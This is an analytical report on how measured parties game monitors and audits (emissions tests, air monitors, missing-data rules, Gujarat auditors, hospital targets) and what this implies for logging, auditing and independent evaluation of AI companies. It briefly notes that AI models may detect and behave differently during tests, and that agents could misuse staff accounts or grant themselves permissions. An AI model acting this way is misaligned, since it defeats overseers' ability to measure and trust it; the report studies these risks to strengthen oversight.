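### A car that could detect its test

Regulators test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car drives on rollers and follows a fixed speed profile. The profile is public so that every manufacturer faces the same test, but this also lets a manufacturer write software that detects the test, as Volkswagen did. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the code that carmakers used. According to UC San Diego, where three of them worked, Volkswagen's code checked conditions such as distance, speed and steering wheel position. If these matched a test, the car's computer turned its emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving it turned them down, because controlling a diesel engine's emissions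 can reduce performance or use more fuel.

The gap came to light when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on real roads in California with portable instruments. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, compared the results with the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, about 0.043 grams per kilometre. They also had two of the cars tested on rollers at the state's laboratory.

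| Car | On rollers | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | About 0.4 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as on the laboratory rollers. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the road figures, since the laboratory test includes a cold start.

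Thompson and colleagues identified the cars only by letter and warned against generalising from three vehicles. Their road results did not prove cheating, because real roads are harder on an engine than the test, and even car C exceeded the limit on hills. West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) indicates that the two high emitters were Volkswagens. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes how questions raised by the study led regulators to the software. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused the company of breaking the law. EPA says about 590,000 vehicles were affected and that they emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving.

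Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same reassuring result. The problem appeared only in a second measurement, taken in conditions the software did not classify as a test.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

Volkswagen's software broke the law, but a published timetable can cause a milder form of the same problem without any false reading or illegal device.

When an American county exceeds the national limits on fine particles in the air, new factories there have to install the strictest pollution controls, and the federal government can withhold money for roads. Many of the monitors that measure these particles need someone to change a filter and send it to a laboratory. In 1993, EPA estimated that a site costs about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. Many sites therefore run every sixth day, on dates that EPA publishes before the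 year begins.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare air pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five unmonitored days between them. Near 1,193 monitoring sites, from 2001 to 2013, the air held 1.6% more particles on an average unmonitored day than on a monitored one. Particle levels hardly differed among the five unmonitored days.

The gap is hard to explain innocently, because neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap at sites that monitored every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly kept the same timetable but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a one-in-six-day monitor shut down, the gap around it disappeared.

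If pollution at ground level follows the satellite readings, a 1.6% gap makes the recorded average about 1.3% too low (5/6 × 1.6%). One of the limits was a three-year average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, so even this small error would let a county with a true average of 15.1 record 14.9 and pass.

The gap was also largest, at more than 7%, after months in which a county's readings had been above 15, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Zou's comparison of monitoring sites before and after they closed suggests that the gaming slightly reduced pollution on monitored days, which were one in six, without moving it to other days.

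Local governments probably contributed to the gap. They see the monitoring results and share the penalties, whereas a factory owner usually doesn't know what the monitors recorded last month. In 346 areas that warn residents about bad air and ask them to drive less, officials were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. But Zou estimates that the monitoring timetable influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, which seems too few to explain most of the gap.

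Industry may account for more of the gaps. Counties with many wood-product factories were especially likely to have large ones. These factories run at about 60% of capacity, so they can move production between days more easily than a coal-fired power station that runs around the clock. Zou did not observe any official asking a factory to slow down on a particular date, so industry's role remains an inference from where the gaps were.

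Sites that ran every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, which Zou could not distinguish from zero. More frequent monitoring left fewer unmonitored days and apparently made gaming less worthwhile. Zou also considers monitoring on random dates, but someone has to visit each site and prepare a filter, so local officials would probably learn the dates in advance.

### When China automated its monitors

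China went further and replaced pollution figures that local officials could influence with automatic readings. The old figures had shown suspiciously few days just above the cut-off for a "blue-sky day".

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 comparisons of reported PM10 just before and just after the day monitoring became automatic. Reported pollution rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. This method, called regression discontinuity, separates a change in reporting from a change in actual pollution. New factories and changes in the weather can also affect pollution, but there is no reason to expect them on the day a city switches monitors. The cities also switched on different days, so a single national event could not explain the jumps.

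A 35% jump means that the old figures were about 26% below the new ones (1 − 1/1.35). Fraud may not explain the whole gap, since the old equipment may also have read low. Greenstone and colleagues call the earlier information "biased and imperfect", which is consistent with both explanations. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, so the low figures, whatever their cause, had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

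Automatic air monitors made it harder to fabricate readings, so some officials changed the air around the sensors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describe officials spraying water near monitoring stations. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became too low.

Cities also made real pollution cuts, concentrated near the monitors. Because the monitors now ran all the time, officials could no longer choose the day, but they still knew where the monitors were. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that automation reduced pollution next to the monitors by 3.2% relative to areas farther away. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes research that found 121 documents from 72 cities with special measures near monitors,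 such as restrictions on coal and traffic. Industrial activity within three kilometres of a monitor became about 10% less likely than in unmonitored areas. Residents near the monitors presumably breathed cleaner air, but the readings became a worse guide to the rest of the city.

### A rule for missing hours

People who run a continuous monitor can also switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, examined an air monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of shutting down during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. The monitor had collected 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. The researchers also tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

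American power stations have less reason to lose data. Since the 1990s the government has run a market in sulphur dioxide permits, in which a station needs one permit for every ton it emits. Most stations that burn fossil fuels must measure their emissions continuously and send the EPA the hourly figures every quarter. If missing hours counted as zero, a station could save money by switching off its monitor whenever its emissions rose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* instead requires the station to fill each gap with a number that gets less favourable as its monitoring record gets worse.

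| Hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | 95th percentile, or the average if higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Under 80% | Highest concentration the station could potentially emit | The same |

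An operator who loses a lot of data will probably have to pay for emissions that never happened. EPA (2021) found that stations had measured 99.4% of the hourly data it examined for 2015 to 2019. Sulphur dioxide concentration was missing for 0.9% of hours. About 42% of all hours with substituted data used values that EPA considers highly likely to overstate emissions.

The rule is still lenient about short gaps. A station that ran all year could lose 438 hours of data and keep 95%. If it switched off its monitor only during brief periods of high emissions, it could fill each gap with the average of two cleaner hours. The small amount of missing data suggests this is not common, though the substituted figures don't show what the chimneys emitted in those hours.

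The station also has to use substitute values if a monitor misses or fails a required accuracy test, so it can't avoid the penalty by leaving a badly calibrated instrument running. Without such tests, a harsh rule for missing data would give stations a reason to report false readings rather than none.

### Review weeks, samples and complete logs

Most proposals for checking human oversight of AI would include the equivalent of a laboratory test or a monitoring timetable. If a company's engineers catch 90% of serious errors in four announced review weeks a year and 50% in the other 48, an auditor who visits in the review weeks will record 90%, although the average for the year is 53%. This can happen without anyone lying, because managers can postpone difficult work and give people more time to read in those weeks.

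The AI, too, may behave differently during a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell tests from real use.

Alternatively, the company's computers can automatically log each action an agent takes, for auditors to use. The log can include the commands the agent ran, the files it changed, each request for approval, and who responded and when.

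| Method | Can staff tell when it is on? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Announced review week | Yes | The rest of the year |
| Days chosen in advance for logging | Yes, if the dates leak | Days without a log |
| Complete log, with days chosen afterwards | No | Rare events on days nobody examines |
| Complete log, with automatic analysis of every entry | It is always on | Work outside the logged systems |

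Choosing which days to audit after they have passed seems the best starting point for a regulator. Unlike an air filter, which has to be running on the day it samples, an auditor can read an earlier day's log. The company would have to record everything, but the auditor would only have to read the logs for the chosen days. Staff who can't predict which days the auditor will choose have to treat every day as if it might be examined. Software could also search the full logs for events that a small sample would miss, such as an agent giving itself new permissions.

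China's experience suggests that gaming would shift to work the log doesn't cover. If the log covers only a company's main coding tool, a team in a hurry could run its agents on another system. If the rules require logs only for "critical" work, managers could label less of it critical. Auditors can have a complete log of one system and still know very little about work done elsewhere, so they would need to compare the log with a measure that covers the whole company, such as how much computing power each project used.

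### What an approval in the log proves

A reliable log can prove that someone using a particular account approved a change at a particular time. It can also prove the order of events. If an agent started an experiment at 14:02 and the approval arrived at 14:10, the approval did not control whether the experiment began. A log can also show that an employee approved 60 changes in a minute, which is strong evidence that the employee barely reviewed them.

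A log can't prove that the approver understood the change, or even looked at the screen, however good its timestamps are. If an agent can use an employee's account, the approval may not have come from a person. Separate credentials for people and agents would help with that. A log would still strengthen the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, because the auditor could choose old approvals at random and see what the approver had in front of them at the time.

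Continuous measurement also changes what people do. It works much better for sulphur dioxide than for approvals because the instrument in the chimney measures the harm itself, so a factory's operator can satisfy the regulator only by emitting less or tampering with the monitor. When a company counts approvals, an engineer can satisfy it by clicking "approve" without reviewing the work.

### Who keeps the log, and what happens to gaps

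The company that runs the agents will normally hold their logs, and it also has a reason to change them. The EU's AI Act requires the developers and users of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short if an error takes a year to surface.

A regulator can detect later changes to a company's records without keeping a copy of them. The company's software can calculate a hash for each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a character. Each calculation also includes the previous record's hash. The company sends the latest hash to the regulator every day. If someone later rewrites an approval from March, the recalculated hashes will no longer match the ones the regulator holds. This doesn't catch an entry that was false from the beginning, or an action that the software never logged.

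The power-station rule is a useful model for handling missing records. Suppose that agents take 10,000 important actions in a month and people approve 9,000 of them, a true approval rate of 90%. If the company loses the records of 500 unapproved actions and calculates the rate without them, it rises to 9,000/9,500, or 95%. If the regulator instead counts every missing record as an unapproved action, the rate stays at 90% and the company gains nothing by losing the records. Under this rule, losing records of approved actions would lower the rate.

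To apply this rule, the regulator has to know that 500 records are missing. A power station's electricity output shows when it was running, but an agent may leave no such trace. Numbering the log entries consecutively would reveal deletions, and records from the servers that run the models could reveal activity that was never logged. The regulator could treat a brief, documented outage more leniently, as happens with power stations, because even careful companies have computer failures.

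The unfavourable value for missing records is harder to choose for a delegation indicator, because a company may want either a high or a low figure. If missing records count as AI work, a company that wants to look highly automated could benefit from losing them. The regulator would have to know which figure benefits the company before deciding how to fill the gaps.

### Privacy and trade secrets

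A log of every approval also records how each employee spends the day. Managers could use it to rank people or to find out who takes long breaks, and the Meta employees who sued over layoffs claim the company used activity data in a similar way. Staff who fear this will have more reason to produce activity for the log. A company could replace names with codes and let only auditors see the key. Each person would need to keep the same code, though, or auditors could not notice that one reviewer had approved half of the company's changes. In a small team, colleagues could probably still work out who that reviewer was.

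The contents of the log are even more sensitive for the company because an agent's instructions and results can reveal which ideas the company is testing and which have failed. A complete copy would be valuable to a competitor or a hacker. Deleting the text would protect those ideas but leave the auditor with little more than times and clicks. Sending only hashes and totals to the regulator would reduce the risk, and an examiner could read the sensitive entries on the company's premises. METR worked in roughly this way at Anthropic, where it saw evidence that the company would not publish. Outsiders then have to rely on the examiner's account.

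## Who pays and admits the checkers

How a checker got the job matters when outsiders have to rely on the checker's account. A cross-check tests a company's self-report against an independent measurement of the same thing. The measurement loses its independence if the company can choose the checker, set the fee, limit what the checker sees or withhold the findings.

A company can get a favourable audit without bribing anyone. Suppose its true figure is exactly at a threshold it wants to stay below, so an honest auditor's estimate is as likely to fall above the threshold as below it. If the company can sound out five honest auditors before hiring one, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one leans towards a figure below the threshold. The company can hire that auditor and get a favourable report that the auditor sincerely believes.

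A company that controls publication can get the same effect after the audit. If ten audits produce five good results and five bad ones, and companies suppress four of the bad ones, the public sees five good results and one bad one. Some New York employers apparently did this with their bias audits.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification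 for a false report.

Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, and estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

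Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of the 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions and put them under new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
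| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured again at a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee that depended on the checks |

In back-checks, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditor, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that back-checks could happen, but the colleges arrived unannounced. If each factory had an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsified readings at ten factories would have only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them would be checked.

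In the second year, the 25% of auditors whose readings differed most from the back-checks received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next 25% received 40,000, and the most accurate 50% received 52,500. The average fee stayed at 45,000, so rewarding accuracy did not make the system more expensive.

#### Readings just under the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at factories under the usual system. They did not warn the auditors or give the results to the regulator. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same factories.

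Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of factories were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

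The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have clustered there if the cause were innocent, such as factories cleaning up just enough to pass or officials setting the limit where most factories already were. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so some factories could have run their filters for the day, but that would not explain why the back-checks found more *very low* readings than the auditors did. An auditor who wrote down a narrow pass without measuring would give that reading to very clean factories as well as dirty ones.

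Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some auditors still cheated. Auditors reported 39% of factories as just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The experiment also shows that the improvement came from changing the terms of the auditors' work, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution under the reform than in their ordinary business.

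About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution again and found that it was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about one in ten factories in the study.

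#### Which part of the reform worked?

Factories were randomly assigned to the reform, so the experiment gives strong evidence that the reform as a whole changed the auditors' reports and reduced pollution. It can't show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got every part. The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reporting further, but they could not test this by random assignment.

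They argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from paying the auditor extra on the side. And an auditor assigned at random can't measure much if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs.

The higher fee was probably not the whole explanation. It was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but an auditor who had been inventing readings would have had to spend roughly 26,000 more to start taking them. The extra money made honest work affordable but not especially profitable. The auditor would have earned more by keeping the money and continuing to invent readings, but the back-checks made that risky.

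### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is among the most thorough outside checks of AI R&D automation so far. The equivalent of about two and a half people worked on it full-time for METR from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny, METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

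METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic decided what to show and could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

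METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its power to withhold most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence withheld, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of what was holding its research back.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

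This reason is plausible, and even a critic of Anthropic might not want rivals to copy whatever doubled the company's pace. But keeping the same evidence secret also protects Anthropic from anyone who might interpret it differently. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions this reason justifies, and METR recorded the reason without endorsing it.

#### From approval to redaction

These terms were better than some earlier ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that previous arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. That power lets a company block an unfavorable report. If the company can only redact, it has to let the conclusion through, and under the November terms readers also learn that something is missing.

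METR's Frontier Risk Report came from a pilot that gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI some control over what was disclosed. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits after hearing their comments. Any company could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its private information. The companies could also redact that information, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

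METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Any careful author might drop such a claim, but METR had a reason to be stricter about claims that would annoy a company. It wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

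METR has nevertheless published criticism of a company that gave it access, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended reading the original. Anyone can therefore see what METR thought before the company responded.

### What readers can check

Readers of the November assessment can follow METR's analysis of benchmark scores, see how much the result changes when METR varies its assumptions, and see which kinds of evidence are missing. But METR's overall judgement, including its guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused, draws on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Experts who disagree about that guess therefore can't settle the matter from the assessment alone.

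METR in turn had to trust Anthropic. It worked from the company's records and interviews with its staff, and Brinsa notes that it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges took their own samples of smoke and water. METR's approach was weaker than measuring again, but it was still a real check because, to go undetected, false figures would have to agree with one another and with what about fifteen interviews revealed.

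Anthropic also narrowed the scope of the audit partway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, a split that Chan and colleagues also want companies to report. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached a conclusion. The company could therefore decide, during the audit, which of its figures an outsider would test, though dropping the check doesn't mean the answer was embarrassing. Readers know about this change only because METR disclosed it.

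An evaluator that refuses fees removes one source of pressure, but it still needs access to advanced AI. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew these, METR would lose resources for its other work as well as for an assessment. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

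Job prospects also put pressure on auditors. One member of the METR team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. These precautions are sensible, but AI companies remain an obvious next employer for many people qualified to audit them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should have to trust their judgement as little as possible. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell competent evaluators from lenient ones, and a company gains less by choosing a lenient one. Cotra works at METR, so this standard also applies to METR's own work. The November assessment falls short of that standard because of what Anthropic withheld.

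### Who will audit the other companies?

In September 2026, Anthropic and other AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), one of them is to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

If each company hires and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat before the reform. The auditors could still produce useful reports, particularly if they have reputations to protect and the right to publish. That right will depend on contracts the companies negotiate.

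Under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies can then verify their claims. The law doesn't require companies to hire an outside auditor. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and a dozen co-authors call this approach "trust but verify". The state selects and pays the officials who do the checking, so companies can't choose a lenient auditor. But the officials start from evidence that the companies produce, and the law lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions.

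The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". It also calls for the state to receive enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Until the state has more people who can test a company's claims, it will be able to verify less than the text of the law suggests.

#### Evaluators with a desk in the building

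Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and in October it began giving such access to METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace and could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

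An evaluator who is on site every week is harder to prepare for than one who announces a visit. Embedded evaluators can also notice things they wouldn't have known to ask about.

Amodei compared the checkers to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

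METR has published criticism of both of Anthropic's risk reports, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. But METR can only inform the public and can't compel Anthropic to do anything.

Anthropic says that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. It is working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with other organisations. Having several evaluators makes a lenient assessment easier to notice if they examine the same things, but if each covers a different subject, there is still only one assessment of each.

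| Arrangement | Who selects the checker? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | Who can withhold findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The factory admits auditors on agreed dates; back-checks are unannounced | Reports go to the regulator |
| METR's assessment, August to October 2026 | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | No fee; Anthropic supplies tokens | Anthropic | Anthropic can redact evidence but not conclusions |
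| METR's embedded team | Anthropic | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Presumably each company | Presumably each company | Each company | Depends on the contracts |
| State officials under SB 53 | California | California | The company produces the evidence; the state can question it | The company can redact trade secrets in public documents |

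### Where the comparison with Gujarat breaks down

The Gujarat reform may not work for AI. Copying it would mean having a public body assign auditors to AI companies at random, pay them from a common fund and send a second team to repeat some of the work. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from pollution in ways that matter here.

The most serious difference is in the measurement. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same technology and standard procedures to measure milligrams per cubic metre. If an auditor reported 140 and a back-checker found 300, one of them was probably wrong or the factory had changed. In measuring the acceleration of AI research, METR got very different answers from the same benchmark data by changing its assumptions, so two honest teams could disagree as much as an honest team and a dishonest one.

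That would undermine the accuracy bonus in particular, because a fund that paid auditors for agreeing with a second team would encourage them to guess what that team would say, and both might settle on whichever figure seemed least controversial. Cotra argues more broadly that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. On this view, evaluators should spend more time producing evidence and less time certifying statements. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

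But this objection applies more to some AI indicators than to others. Two auditors with the same complete log should agree on how many changes an employee approved within two seconds of opening them, and should get similar counts of the planted errors reviewers caught. Back-checks could work well for such figures, even if they can't settle how much AI speeds up research. Comprehension audits would probably fall in between, because auditors would have to judge what counts as an adequate explanation.

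Confidentiality is also a harder problem in AI. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a factory's sulphur reading but could gain a great deal from a detailed account of why an AI company's research sped up. Paying auditors from a central fund would make them less dependent on the company, but it would not make the evidence safer to publish. A regulator could let a second evaluator examine the redacted material under the same confidentiality rules, which would give the public two independent opinions, though it still couldn't see the evidence.

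Another problem is a shortage of qualified people, which the Gujarat experiment did not face. In its first year, 42 audit firms were active, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it could take. Each team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and two members with at least a year's experience. If the regulator had disqualified one firm for cheating, dozens of others could have replaced it.

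Far fewer organisations can assess an AI company's internal research. If only three were qualified, random assignment would still give each company a one-in-three chance of getting the evaluator it would have picked. Disqualifying one for poor work would remove a third of the country's capacity, so the threat of disqualification would not be very convincing. Strict rules against conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

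A central fund could ease this shortage over time by paying enough for people to make a career of auditing AI companies without hoping to join one. The fund would also have to buy computing power, since an evaluator who uses a company's free tokens still partly depends on it. None of this requires agreement on how to measure acceleration, so governments could change who selects and pays the auditors now, and later add accuracy bonuses for the figures that two teams can measure in the same way.

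## Designing indicators and forecasting questions that withstand pressure

Independent auditors would make gaming harder but not eliminate it, so regulators also have to decide how much they can tolerate. A target can do good even when people game it. In the early 2000s, English hospitals manipulated their waiting-time figures, sometimes with terrible results, but patients still got treated sooner.

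### Shorter waits and manipulated lists

In 2000 the British government announced that by March 2001 no patient in England should wait more than 18 months for a planned hospital admission. It then lowered the limit in steps, to six months by the end of 2005. Officials published each hospital's results. Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs, and those who did well got more freedom to run their hospitals.

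Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and collected evidence of gaming. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to meet an eight-minute target. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and some kept people outside in ambulances until they were confident of meeting the target. Nine hospital trusts, the bodies that run the hospitals, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

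But waits really did fall. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland, which had much the same health policies until 1999 and did not adopt the English system. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait for a planned admission fell by 13 days. The wait at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeds, fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more of these patients. The researchers found no drop in emergency admissions, no sign that hospitals treated long waiters ahead of urgent cases, and no rise in death rates. They did find that hospitals had suspended patients from the list or removed them.

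Suspending a patient stopped the clock in the official count. An earlier study by the same team, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), avoided this problem by using discharge records, which measure the full time from the decision to admit a patient until admission. Neither the English nor the Scottish government used these records to monitor waiting times. In them, the share of patients waiting more than six months fell by about 20% relative to Scotland, the share waiting more than nine months by 35%, and the share waiting more than a year by 60%. Discharge records still miss anyone a hospital removed from the list without treating. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) made a similar comparison with Wales, where hospitals faced different consequences for missing a target, and also found that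 the English system had reduced waits.

Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* examined emergency departments in all 155 English hospital trusts. It found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the predicted side effects. This is hard to reconcile with patients waiting in ambulances, but inspectors described what particular hospitals did, while a national study can detect only harm common enough to affect the averages. Propper and colleagues' death rates, for example, would not reflect the eye patients' loss of sight.

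Patient surveys give a rough idea of how much of the reported improvement in emergency department waits was real. Bevan and Hood report that 69% of patients surveyed in 2002/03 and 77% in 2004/05 said they had spent less than four hours in the department, a gain of 8 percentage points. The official figure rose by 19 points, from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004/05. The dates don't match exactly, and people misremember how long they waited, but the surveys suggest that waits improved by less than the official figures showed.

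Scotland's figures were misleading too, although its managers faced much weaker pressure. In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people there were waiting for admission, but the published count left out 28% of them, for reasons such as having put off an appointment or being a low clinical priority. On the published figures, almost nobody waited more than a year. Propper and colleagues found that Scotland would have missed the one-year target under England's counting rules.

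### When a gamed target is still worth having

The hospital evidence suggests judging any target by comparing the improvement in what people care about with the harm done by a less accurate number. The English targets achieved the improvement the government wanted, which was shorter waits. Researchers could also recover some of the lost information from discharge records and surveys that hospital managers had little reason to manipulate.

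An AI oversight target could pass the same test. Suppose a regulator sets a target for the share of risky AI-written changes that people review. The reported share rises from 70% to 95%, and tests with planted errors show that reviewers now catch 60% of serious flaws, up from 50%. Review has improved, but by much less than the reported share.

The danger is that the regulator believes the 95% and lets the company automate more. With 100 serious flaws a year, reviewers would have missed 50 before the target and 40 after it. If the extra automation raises the number of flaws to 150, reviewers will miss 60. In this example, the target does more harm than good once the number of flaws grows by more than a quarter.

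Regulators have less to gain from turning delegation indicators into targets. They usually want to know how much research AI does because the answer affects other decisions, such as how much security to require. If companies game the figure, regulators lose that information and nothing else improves to make up for it. The exception is a regulator who wants to limit delegation itself, because a cap might slow delegation even if companies misreported part of it.

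### Four ways to make gaming harder

Manheim describes several ways to make a metric harder to game, the most obvious of which is secrecy. A regulator might privately check how often reviewers open the files an AI agent has changed before approving the changes. Companies that know the regulator is measuring review, but don't know how, have to improve review in general.

A secret measure tends not to stay secret, because people work it out from who gets rewarded. Officials judged by the results may also leak it. There are only a handful of AI companies to regulate, so a single request for file-opening times would reveal this measure. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best for a measure used once and then replaced, like the questions in an exam. Secrecy also prevents the company from checking the calculation and the public from telling whether the regulator treats all companies alike.

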